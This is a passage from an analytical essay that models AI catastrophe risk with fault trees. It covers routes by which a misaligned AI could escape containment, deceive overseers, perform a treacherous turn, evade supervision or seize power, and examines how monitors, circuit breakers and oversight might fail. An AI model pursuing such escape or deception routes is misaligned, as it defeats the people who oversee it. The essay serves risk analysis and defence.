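Soares also concedes that some of the requirements trade off against each other. A good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or for poor coordination around the world. Suppose an adequate solution works only if the team is good and the world is well coordinated, while an excellent one works regardless. Let A be the failure to find even an adequate solution, E the failure to find an excellent one, D a dysfunctional team and C a failure of coordination. If a good team and good coordination were always necessary, the top event would be A + D + C. With the trade-off it is

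T = A + E · D + E · C

A dysfunctional team or a failure of coordination now causes catastrophe only if there is also no excellent solution. The lack of an adequate solution is still enough by itself.

If survival requires an adequate solution, a good team and good coordination, and each has an independent 0.7 chance, the probability of survival is about 0.34. If the 0.7 chance of an adequate solution includes a 0.3 chance of an excellent one, which would be enough without a good team or good coordination, the probability rises to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.50.

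Several items on Soares's list contain alternatives of this kind. He thinks a leading organization would probably have enough time if nobody else could build AGI for several years, or if everyone who could was cautious and friendly. Running out of time would then require both a close rival and a reckless developer. Similarly, alignment researchers need problems where their work can add up, problems that don't require many steps in sequence, or a lot of time, and they would fail only if they had none of these.

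### Whether the misaligned system wins

None of these failures is a catastrophe until somebody runs a misaligned system and the system defeats everyone who tries to stop it. A commenter on the post, titotal, objected that Soares treats this last step as nearly certain without even stating it as a premise. If W is the event that an early misaligned system defeats humanity, the tree becomes

T = (F1 + F2 + … + F15) · W

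and every cut set has order two. Each failure on the list is enough by itself only if W is a standing condition.

Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected our ancestors for scientific ability, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. In Go, only about a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional and the last time a professional beat one of the best programs. Bensinger calls this a strong hint, not a proof. It does show that AI can go quickly from roughly our level to far beyond it. But a Go program can practise millions of times on a perfect copy of the game, and no AI has such a copy of the world on which to practise taking it over.

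Soares's argument therefore depends on the claim that a single AI system would be unstoppable. If that claim is wrong, each of the fifteen failures he lists could still produce a misaligned AI, but somebody might be able to contain it.

### Routes that need more than one event

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that there are many pathways to catastrophe, that each could be "sufficient by itself", and that people have to deal with all of them. An AI might gain a decisive advantage, for example, because somebody finds the right algorithm when powerful hardware is already cheap and plentiful. Machines might also design faster or smarter machines, or people might gradually hand power over. Sotala is replying to critics, who often say that an AI takeover needs a long chain of events in which a system escapes, becomes powerful and avoids detection.

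A later summary of the argument, Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), has a table whose rows list options for where an AI's power could come from, how it could become free to act, how large its advantage is, when it turns against people and how many AIs there are. Each example scenario combines entries from all the rows.

The options within each row of the table are alternatives, but the rows for power and freedom are joined by an AND gate, so a catastrophe needs one option from each. The table lists four main sources of power (a takeoff by one AI, a takeoff by many, a few crucial capabilities, or a gradual shift) and three main ways of becoming free (escape, deliberate release, or staying confined while effectively in control). These combine into twelve cut sets, none of which consists of a single event. People could block all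 twelve by closing off the three ways of becoming free, even if every source of power remained available.

The rows overlap, though, because social manipulation appears in both. An AI that could persuade almost anybody of almost anything might use that one ability both to escape containment and to gain power. This is the same substitution the pessimists made for containment, law and rivals, but here it requires less than superintelligence. Sotala points out that an AI doesn't have to be better than humans at everything, only at whatever a takeover requires. Developers might also release a system on purpose, for profit or because they trust it, so it would have no containment to escape.

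Some of these scenarios also end in less than existential catastrophe, since Sotala counts any disaster that kills at least ten million people. In one scenario, many weakly capable AIs attack early because each fears that a stronger rival will move first. They do catastrophic damage before society contains them. The turmoil could then help cause a worse failure in another AI project, but that would be a further event.

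*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats both kinds of model as simplifications, because the same disaster can have some routes that require a single condition and others that require several. Whether one event is enough therefore depends on the route.

Catastrophe through misuse, which Soares left out, appears to need several failures. Barak points out that people who want to use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon face physical obstacles as well as a lack of knowledge, and AI advice mostly helps with the knowledge. Knowledge is potentially the largest obstacle to using biological weapons, but better detection, protective equipment and rapid vaccines could still limit the harm. If a model helped an attacker, the physical obstacles and the public health response would have to fail too. Barak expects that as openly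 available models improve, developers won't always be able to keep the advice from people, so he sees models' refusals as a way to gain time for the other defences.

People could also use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person could replace those soldiers and officials. For this to work, AI has to become far more capable than it was in 2025, governments and militaries have to deploy it, and the checks on whom it obeys have to fail. A small group with exclusive access to very capable systems could possibly do without that deployment, by using them to develop weapons or take control of military systems. The group would still have to get that access, use it and overcome resistance.

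One form of this route comes closer to needing only one failure. The head of an AI company might have its systems secretly make the next generation loyal to him or her, and that generation would do the same to the one after it. If nobody noticed, one act could compromise every system descended from the first, including those that a military later bought. Forethought recommends that militaries buy from several independent suppliers, which would make one such act insufficient. A powerful leader could also remove many of the safeguards, but Forethought thinks some would survive, such as terms of service that the developer enforces technically, because no leader acting alone could remove them.

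A coup in one country is not an existential catastrophe, but Forethought warns that its leaders might go on to control the rest of the world and hold power indefinitely. Humans would still be in control, though very few of them. If the AI systems that carried out the coup were secretly misaligned, they might later take power from those leaders. That would meet the stricter definition, but it would require another failure.

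O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, who mapped paths to uncontrollable AI during the AI Safety Camp programme, add accidents with AI that is neither misaligned nor out of control. In one example, an AI-run cyberattack destroys most of the world's connected infrastructure and civilization collapses. The attack is a single event, but the collapse would be irreversible only if the survivors could not rebuild.

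O'Connell and colleagues also suspect that most of the other routes end with one dominant misaligned AI. In their view, if several AIs compete, the one that improves fastest overtakes the rest, and if people use one AI to dominate the world, they come to depend on it until it is really in charge. If they are right, preventing a dominant misaligned AI would block all of those routes. The argument assumes that the AIs' abilities can keep growing at different speeds with no effective limit. The main historical evidence they give is that our ancestors wiped out the other human species.

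Barak guesses almost the opposite. If the transition to AGI ends badly, he expects a combination of factors rather than a single cause, as in the First World War. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist attack using AI leads the US government to restrict new models. The United States and China then race in secret until one of them strikes first. Not every step is necessary, since a secret race could lead to war without the job losses.

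### Small risks, many times over

Even a route that takes several failures is likely to succeed eventually if it gets enough chances. Suppose each of n systems has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that a given system does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Risk per system | 100 systems | 1,000 systems | 10,000 systems |
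|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.99% | practically certain |

The formula is the same whether p is the probability of one failure or of several together. If a catastrophe takes three independent failures in the same system, each with a probability of 0.1, then p is 0.001, and with a thousand such systems the risk is 63%. Each additional system adds another cut set, which still contains three failures. Correlation between systems lowers the risk, and it would be high among copies of the same model because they are likely to go wrong in the same situations. If all thousand systems always failed together, the risk would be 0.1%, the same as for one system.

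The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use this kind of reasoning in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) to argue against relying on oversight, which they define as reliably detecting and disabling AI systems that would destroy us. Oversight is the last of four layers in their model of survival, so they ask whether it would work once powerful misaligned systems exist. They argue that most safety techniques depend on a fallible "bottleneck", and that each bottleneck leaves a small risk of failure. For example, a human supervisor can miss something, a shutdown switch can break, and programmers can make mistakes in monitoring software.

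They combine this with what they call the "perfection barrier". Humanity has to survive for thousands of years alongside many AI systems in many places, and the systems keep getting more powerful. Small risks add up over that time unless they are perfectly correlated. To keep the total risk over a thousand years at 10%, for example, the average annual risk would have to be about 1 in 9,500. It is hard to imagine human supervisors being that reliable.

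The natural reply is that AI can make AI safer. If the risk were 1% in the first year and better safety tools halved it every year after that, the total risk would stay just under 2% however long humanity lasted. Repeated exposure makes disaster nearly certain only if the yearly risk stops falling or falls too slowly.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that the two sides of the race won't advance evenly. New capabilities will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control them, and enough of these dangerous periods would eventually destroy us even if we were safe most of the time. If one year in every ten had a 1% risk of destroying us, the total risk would be 63% over a thousand years but only 3% over thirty, so this is mainly an argument about the very long run.

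The argument also assumes that the dangerous periods don't become milder as safety improves. Cappelen and colleagues expect this because developers tend to respond to gains in safety by building something more powerful. That describes the industry's behavior so far fairly well, but it is much less clear whether developers would keep doing this for centuries. Cappelen and colleagues also consider the possibility that a serious accident might lead humanity to ban further development.

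In their later replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's suggestion that aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones. A lapse in human oversight would then be fatal only if the aligned systems failed too. If they caught nine out of ten of the dangerous systems that people missed, the 63% risk over a thousand years would fall to about 10%, provided that the aligned systems weren't fooled by the same things that fooled people.

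## The case that every route needs several failures

Someone can accept most of what the pessimists say about training and still deny that one failure is enough. A system with the wrong goal starts out in a world that people own and run. To cause a catastrophe, it has to gain power, keep people from stopping it, and do damage that nobody ever repairs. Each step has its own obstacles, and the optimists claim that intelligence alone doesn't remove all of them. The most concrete attempt to show this concerns extinction, the hardest outcome to bring about.

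### What it would take to kill everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to work out how an AI could exterminate humanity. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as success.

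RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would make less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

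Pathogens came closer. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. Carbon dioxide would not heat the planet enough to kill everyone, since people could move toward the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would be enough, which is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that the greenhouse gas scenario was "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team could not say what part AI would play in it.

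According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things together:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to carry on without humans to maintain it

An AI would be killing the final survivors when most people were already dead and nobody was left to run the power stations and data centres that today's AI depends on.

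The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail, which makes the list look like a cut set of order four. But all four are properties of one system and could have a common origin. Vermeer grants that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. If so, a pessimist can count them as one event, just as Yudkowsky counts the failure of containment and law as part of misalignment. The best reply is that a developer can't train all four into a model. Control of chemical plants depends on who has access to them, and survival without humans requires robots and factories that people must build first. Many people would have to make bad decisions over years, and any of them could decide differently.

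This answer works less well for the model's own abilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning far ahead, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, getting into systems that act on the real world and preventing people from switching it off. There are five abilities here too, but one advance in training could improve most of them at once, so counting them as five separate failures would be a mistake.

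RAND's choice of top event matters even more. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to reduce such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that people who seize power rarely do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in this way could kill everyone later, by any method and over any length of time.

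The objection is right that loss of control requires much less than extinction. In the Dutch example, however, Allied armies drove the Germans out five years later, so the bombing was not enough for a permanent loss of control. An AI that ruled only part of the world would face the same danger from outside. If it ruled the whole world, there would be no outside force to remove it, and RAND's arguments about isolated survivors would give little reassurance.

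The RAND team also considered combinations. A pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres, and a small surviving population might die in a later natural disaster. These routes require more events than a plague that kills everyone by itself, but each event is easier to bring about, so the longer cut set could be more likely.

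### From capability to power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades, and they think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically brings power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. In their account, people might lose control in two steps, with capability first leading to power and power then leading to the loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step, whereas pessimists doubt that anyone can and so try to make extremely powerful systems safe.

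They argue that this is feasible because organizations adopt new technology slowly. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, since factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work before they gained much from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to show that each round of driving was safe before starting a larger one.

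One of their examples is less reassuring than they suggest. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This shows why hospitals should be slow to trust complex models, but a tool with a basic flaw still got through testing and into use.

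If adoption is slow, a misaligned system has to pass many tests before anybody trusts it with an important decision. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may break traffic laws or steal, and its owners will shut it down long before they consider letting it run a factory. The obvious objection is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a clever system behaves well until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, they can examine the inside of a model, and better AI improves detection as well as deception.

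Other protections would work whatever goals the system has. A company can limit a system's access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, audit them, and install a circuit breaker that stops the system when it crosses a safety threshold. Stock markets also use circuit breakers, and regulators added new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in prices that automated trading probably contributed to. Stronger cybersecurity and tougher infrastructure, which countries need against human attackers anyway, would also hinder a misaligned AI. With these protections in place, misalignment would be only one of many events in a cut set.

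AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this argument's two main premises, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. The evidence on speed is mixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that future systems might learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own adoption. But regulation, liability and the difficulty of reorganizing a company slow adoption. The lack of a clear effect on the whole economy could mean that adoption is slow or that the gains come later.

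The speed of adoption may not matter much for the question of cut sets, though. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. A system that escaped from its developer, or acted while still inside the laboratory, wouldn't have to wait either. Slow adoption would mean that such a system controlled less of the economy at the start, but other protections would still have to stop it.

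How well they would do it depends on how far AI outperforms people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gap to be small in most areas that matter. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that chance limits how well anyone can do at either task, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

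Persuasion matters more for a takeover, since an AI without robots needs people to help it. Even here, the prediction would give only partial protection if it held. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that an AI with money could hire people, who might think they were doing an ordinary job.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit one possibility that comes close to a single point of failure. If one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehavior could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The company responsible would later go out of business, but that would not undo the damage. They take this as a reason to prevent such concentration. They exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a serious gap, because an army at war might give a system weapons before it had proved reliable in less dangerous jobs.

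### Six barriers

Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki add a barrier that discussions of alignment often leave out, which is recovery. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* they describe a possible sequence of failures for a misaligned autonomous system:

1. Alignment fails, and the system does not respect its designers' objectives or constraints.
2. Evaluation fails, perhaps because the tests leave out an ability that appears only when the system has certain tools.
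3. Containment fails. This need not involve an escape, since operators may grant broad access for convenience.
4. Governance fails. A company may recognize the danger and deploy the system anyway because it expects competitors to do so.
5. Intervention fails. Warnings may reach the wrong people, or somebody may stop one component while others keep running.
6. Preservation or recovery fails, and the damage becomes permanent.

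The two authors present this as an illustration and say that a route can bypass some of the barriers. For example, evaluators may correctly identify a danger and governance may still fail to prevent deployment. Evaluation has then succeeded, and the catastrophe can happen anyway. Suppose that a dangerous system gets deployed if either evaluation (E) or governance (G) fails. Writing A, C, I and R for the failures of alignment, containment, intervention and recovery, the top event is

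T = A · (E + G) · C · I · R

This has two minimal cut sets, {A, E, C, I, R} and {A, G, C, I, R}. Each contains five failures, so the order is five even though the story has six. In a case of misuse, the system may do exactly what its user wants, and a human with bad intentions then replaces A. The paper also warns that the barriers may not be independent, in which case five failures could have far fewer than five causes.

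Sienicki and Sienicki say that extinction has to be argued for separately. People live in many different places and do not all depend on the same infrastructure, and some could adapt after a disaster. Showing how AI could wreck the world's institutions therefore does not show how it could kill the people who remain. Irreversible collapse also needs its own argument, which must explain why survivors could never rebuild, not just show that they had not done so by some date.

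They express the difference in probabilities. Let D be a disaster on the scale of civilization, X an existential catastrophe, and Q the probability of avoiding X if D happens. Then

P(X) = P(D) · (1 − Q) + P(X without D)

If the chance of disaster is 0.1 and the chance of avoiding the permanent outcomes afterwards is 0.9, the first term is only 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The second term covers permanent outcomes that happen without such a disaster, for example if people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. Recovery from disaster doesn't reduce that part of the risk.

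A pessimist would also object to the figure for Q. Humanity has recovered from plagues and wars, but a misaligned AI that was still running might, unlike a plague, watch for survivors who were rebuilding and attack them. The historical record is therefore a better guide to recovery from accidents, after which the AI has stopped or lost its power, than to recovery from a takeover.

### Carlsmith's six premises

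Narayanan and Kapoor decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. They argue that probability estimates for AI catastrophe are only personal judgments, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model.

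Other people have tried to make those judgments more disciplined by dividing the route into stages. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates the probability of each of six premises by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands the value of power | 0.65 | 0.65 |
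| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, of over a trillion dollars | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.05 |
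| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The result was about 5%. Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% in 2022, and both figures are now mainly of historical interest. Companies are already competing to build and deploy AI agents, so a reader today might treat the first two premises as close to certain. If the other four numbers stay the same, the product rises to about 10%.

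Only about two of the six premises describe failures. The first and second describe what the AI industry is trying to do, so they are standing conditions. The third is about how hard a technical problem is, and the sixth is close to true by definition. The fourth and fifth are that developers deploy a system that seeks power and that nobody manages to stop it, which gives a cut set of about order two. The same question about what to count as a failure applies to formal models, whether they join all their stages with AND gates, like the four-layer model of Cappelen and colleagues, or include alternatives, like the older ASI-PATH fault tree.

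### Five stages and 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The estimate has five stages, each with a chance that the route to catastrophe ends there:

- There is a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents.
- If somebody does, there is a 70% chance that ordinary training is enough to align them. This includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its behavior.
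- If it is not enough, there is a 70% chance that more sophisticated alignment methods work.
- If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that systems do something alarming before they are strong enough to win, and that people respond by shutting them down.
- If people do not, there is a 20% chance that the AI is still unable to kill or disempower everyone.

Catastrophe requires the route to get through all five, and the probability of that is

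0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

None of these safeguards has to be very reliable for the total risk to be low, because several of them would all have to fail. The least effective, humanity's ability to survive a hostile superintelligence, has only a 20% chance of working, and the best fail 30% of the time. Bentham's Bulldog agrees with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would probably win a fight with humanity, and disagrees mainly about how likely such a fight is.

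### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had warned years earlier against reaching low estimates in this way, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that people who divide an event into many stages tend to make three mistakes, all of which lower the estimate, even if they multiply correctly.

Three mistakes can make a multi-stage estimate too low. The first is to treat an optional stage as required. For example, an estimate that includes the probability of an AI escaping will be too low if the AI's developers might release it deliberately. The second is to ignore what has already happened by each stage. The probability of the fourth stage should assume that the first three went badly and take into account what people in that world would know. An estimate based on how often such things go wrong in general will be too low. The third is reluctance to give high probabilities.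 If ten stages each have a true probability of 0.99, the chance of passing all ten is about 0.90, but someone unwilling to go above 0.8 for any stage will report about 0.11.

The reply is that there is nothing wrong with reasoning in stages if one does it properly. By the chain rule of probability,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B)

This is true for any three events, independent or not, as long as each probability is estimated assuming the earlier events have happened, and all three are necessary.

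A small example shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and alignment is easy with probability 0.7 and hard with probability 0.3. Each safeguard has a 0.1 chance of failing if alignment is easy and a 0.9 chance if it is hard. Before anyone knows whether alignment is easy or hard, each safeguard's chance of failing is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

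Cubing 0.34 gives about 0.04, but the correct answer is 0.7 × 0.1³ + 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 0.22, more than five times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer because it adjusts the probability of each later failure for the earlier ones. Once the first safeguard has failed, alignment is probably hard, so the chance that the second fails rises to 0.74. After two failures, the chance that the third fails is 0.88, and 0.34 × 0.74 × 0.88 is about 0.22.

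We can use the same example to measure the other two mistakes. If there is an even chance that the AI can bypass the third safeguard, the careless estimate doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, while the correct one rises only from 0.22 to 0.23, because the third safeguard would rarely have helped by that point. Refusing to go above 0.8 lowers the correct estimate from 0.22 to 0.20. So with only three stages, nearly all of the error comes from failing to condition. Reluctance to give high probabilities causes a large error only when there are many stages.

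Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and meant the five numbers to be conditional, but they may not be conditional enough. Sophisticated methods get a 70% chance of working, the same as ordinary training, even though that figure applies to a world where ordinary training has already failed. That failure would be evidence that alignment is hard, and a reason to doubt the developers, who would also be the ones trying to make the better methods work. Raising the chance that those methods fail from 30% to 60%, and the chance that people fail to shut the systems down from 40% to 60%, triples the estimate to about 8%.

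Critics of the estimate also point out that the shutdown stage depends on five things happening. An AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these has a 0.8 chance, the chance of all five is 0.33 instead of 0.6. But this argument is open to the same objection as the original. Dividing any outcome, including survival, into enough steps can make it look unlikely. A society that noticed the danger and united against it would be more likely than average to win and to enforce a ban, so 0.33 is probably too low.

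The first two factors in this estimate are 0.9 and 0.3, so the product can't exceed 0.27 even if every later safeguard is certain to fail. Reaching the 90% or more that MIRI's leaders give requires a different view of whether ordinary training would produce a misaligned superintelligence. The dispute about the multiple-stage fallacy can explain why one person says 3% and another 10%, but not why someone else says 95%.

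### What to do if catastrophe takes several failures

On a route that needs several failures, people can reduce the risk by improving any one of the safeguards. Halving the chance that one fails halves the chance that they all fail, if the other chances stay the same. It therefore makes sense to begin with whichever safeguard is cheapest or easiest to improve, instead of putting all the effort into alignment.

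Some of the cheapest measures have little to do with AI. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, which would also help against human attackers and natural disasters. He supports research on AI safety but opposes stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. The Existential Risk Observatory calls this "wait and see" approach irresponsible, because some scenarios that fall short of extinction are still very serious.

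Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, by which they mean preparing to limit the harm when something goes wrong. In their 2026 essay they propose using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They contrast this with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, which they say "relies on a single chokepoint". Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy. A country that relied on nonproliferation and neglected other defences would therefore have a single point of failure.

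Recovery needs preparation as well. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resilience. One keeps an incident from becoming so severe that recovery is impossible. The other lets society survive the response itself, since stopping a rogue system might mean shutting down infrastructure people depend on. A country that can't manage without its data centres for a week will hesitate to switch them off, so backups also make intervention more likely to work. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups and alternative communications. For decisions with serious consequences, they want several checks that don't share weaknesses, because five reviewers who all rely on one model may be no better than a single reviewer.

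They also warn that the share of disasters humanity would recover from can be a misleading measure of success, because it can fall even as the world becomes safer. If there is an 8% chance of a mild disaster, which has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, and a 2% chance of a severe one, which has a 30% chance of becoming permanent, the existential risk is 1% and humanity would recover from 90% of disasters. If new safeguards cut the chance of a mild disaster to 2%, the existential risk falls to 0.7%, but humanity would recover from only about 83% of the disasters that remain.

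Most of these measures would help whether catastrophe takes one failure or several. The exception is the wide release of powerful models, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour because it gives defenders better tools and keeps any one company from becoming indispensable. They accept that it might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Yudkowsky and Soares want the opposite, a treaty that puts the world's AI chips under supervision. If they are right that one misaligned superintelligence is enough for catastrophe, every additional group that can build one adds to the risk.

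## Catastrophe by accumulation, without a decisive event

Most of the routes described so far include a decisive event, such as a takeover, a coup or an engineered plague. Some researchers think AI could ruin humanity without one. They worry about job losses, disinformation, surveillance and dependence on machines, none of which could end civilization alone. Many things would have to go wrong, but several of them could go wrong at once and make each other worse.

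### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave this view its usual name, accumulative risk, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, which builds up from emissions that each seem trivial. The paper contrasts it with decisive risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example of a decisive risk is the misaligned superintelligence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear.

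The distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes is about how suddenly they arrive, so it doesn't correspond exactly to cut-set order, the number of failures needed to cause one. A plague that killed everyone would be decisive even if it took five failures to produce. But accumulative routes always involve several harms, and each reduces the resilience that optimists such as Narayanan and Kapoor count on as a defence.

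### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The name comes from the initials of the harms.

| Harm | The situation in 2040 | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalized propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Agreement about basic facts |
| Insecurity | Networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens | Infrastructure, and confidence that messages and documents are genuine |
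| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do | Willingness to cooperate with governments |
| Economic destabilization | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Markets, trade and household incomes |
| Rights infringement | AI systems expose private data and profile people unfairly, so people censor themselves | Criticism that might expose mistakes |

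Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to help restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as conditions change. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

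In a society with stable markets and a trusted government, the same attack would still be terrible, but engineers would restore the power and most people would cooperate while they waited. The earlier harms remove what normally stops one disaster from causing the next.

The weakest part of the MISTER scenario is its claim that humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from the collapse of past civilizations, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. COVID is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but the world also recovered from it. Kasirzadeh explains well how a blackout could become a global disaster, but says much less about why the survivors could never rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats that as a separate claim that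 needs its own argument.

### Whether the trigger is a single point of failure

Let F be the loss of society's resilience and K the cyberattack. If the collapse is permanent, the top event is

T = F · K

and the cut set has order two, or more if F is broken down into the harms that cause it. By 2040 F has already happened, so the attack is enough by itself, like the detection error once the infected worker had reached the building site. But F is a failed safeguard and not a standing condition, so from the viewpoint of a world that still has its resilience, this is not a catastrophe with a single cause.

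A society this fragile might also collapse after a bank failure, a pandemic or a disputed election instead of a cyberattack. Suppose ten such shocks each have an independent 5% chance of happening in a given year. The chance of at least one is about 40% in a year and over 99% in a decade. Completely preventing cyberattacks would lower the yearly figure only to 37%. Preventing F is by far the better target because it would block all ten routes to collapse.

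The need for all five MISTER harms does not make F unlikely, because each harm makes the others more probable. Some shock is very likely to arrive within a decade, so over that period collapse would be almost as probable as F, even though its cut set contains six events (the five harms and the shock).

### Thresholds and feedback

Like a fault tree, this reasoning treats each harm as something that either happens or doesn't. But unemployment and distrust come in degrees, and the degree may determine whether society survives. A standard fault tree also has no loops, because failure passes only upward through the gates. Kasirzadeh does describe loops. In one, governments watch their citizens, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

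*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which AI displaces workers and people lose their autonomy, but it also describes the risk as non-linear and without "a single defining event".

A simple model shows what a list of events leaves out. Suppose damage to society starts at zero, and ordinary shocks cause collapse once it reaches 60 points. AI adds 2 points of new damage every year. Existing damage D also causes further damage at a rate a, while people repair it at a rate r. The change in one year is

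2 + a · D − r · D

| Further damage (a) | Repair (r) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Damage levels off at 40, and society stays safe |
| 8% | 10% | Damage passes 60 after 46 years |
| 12% | 10% | Damage passes 60 after 24 years |

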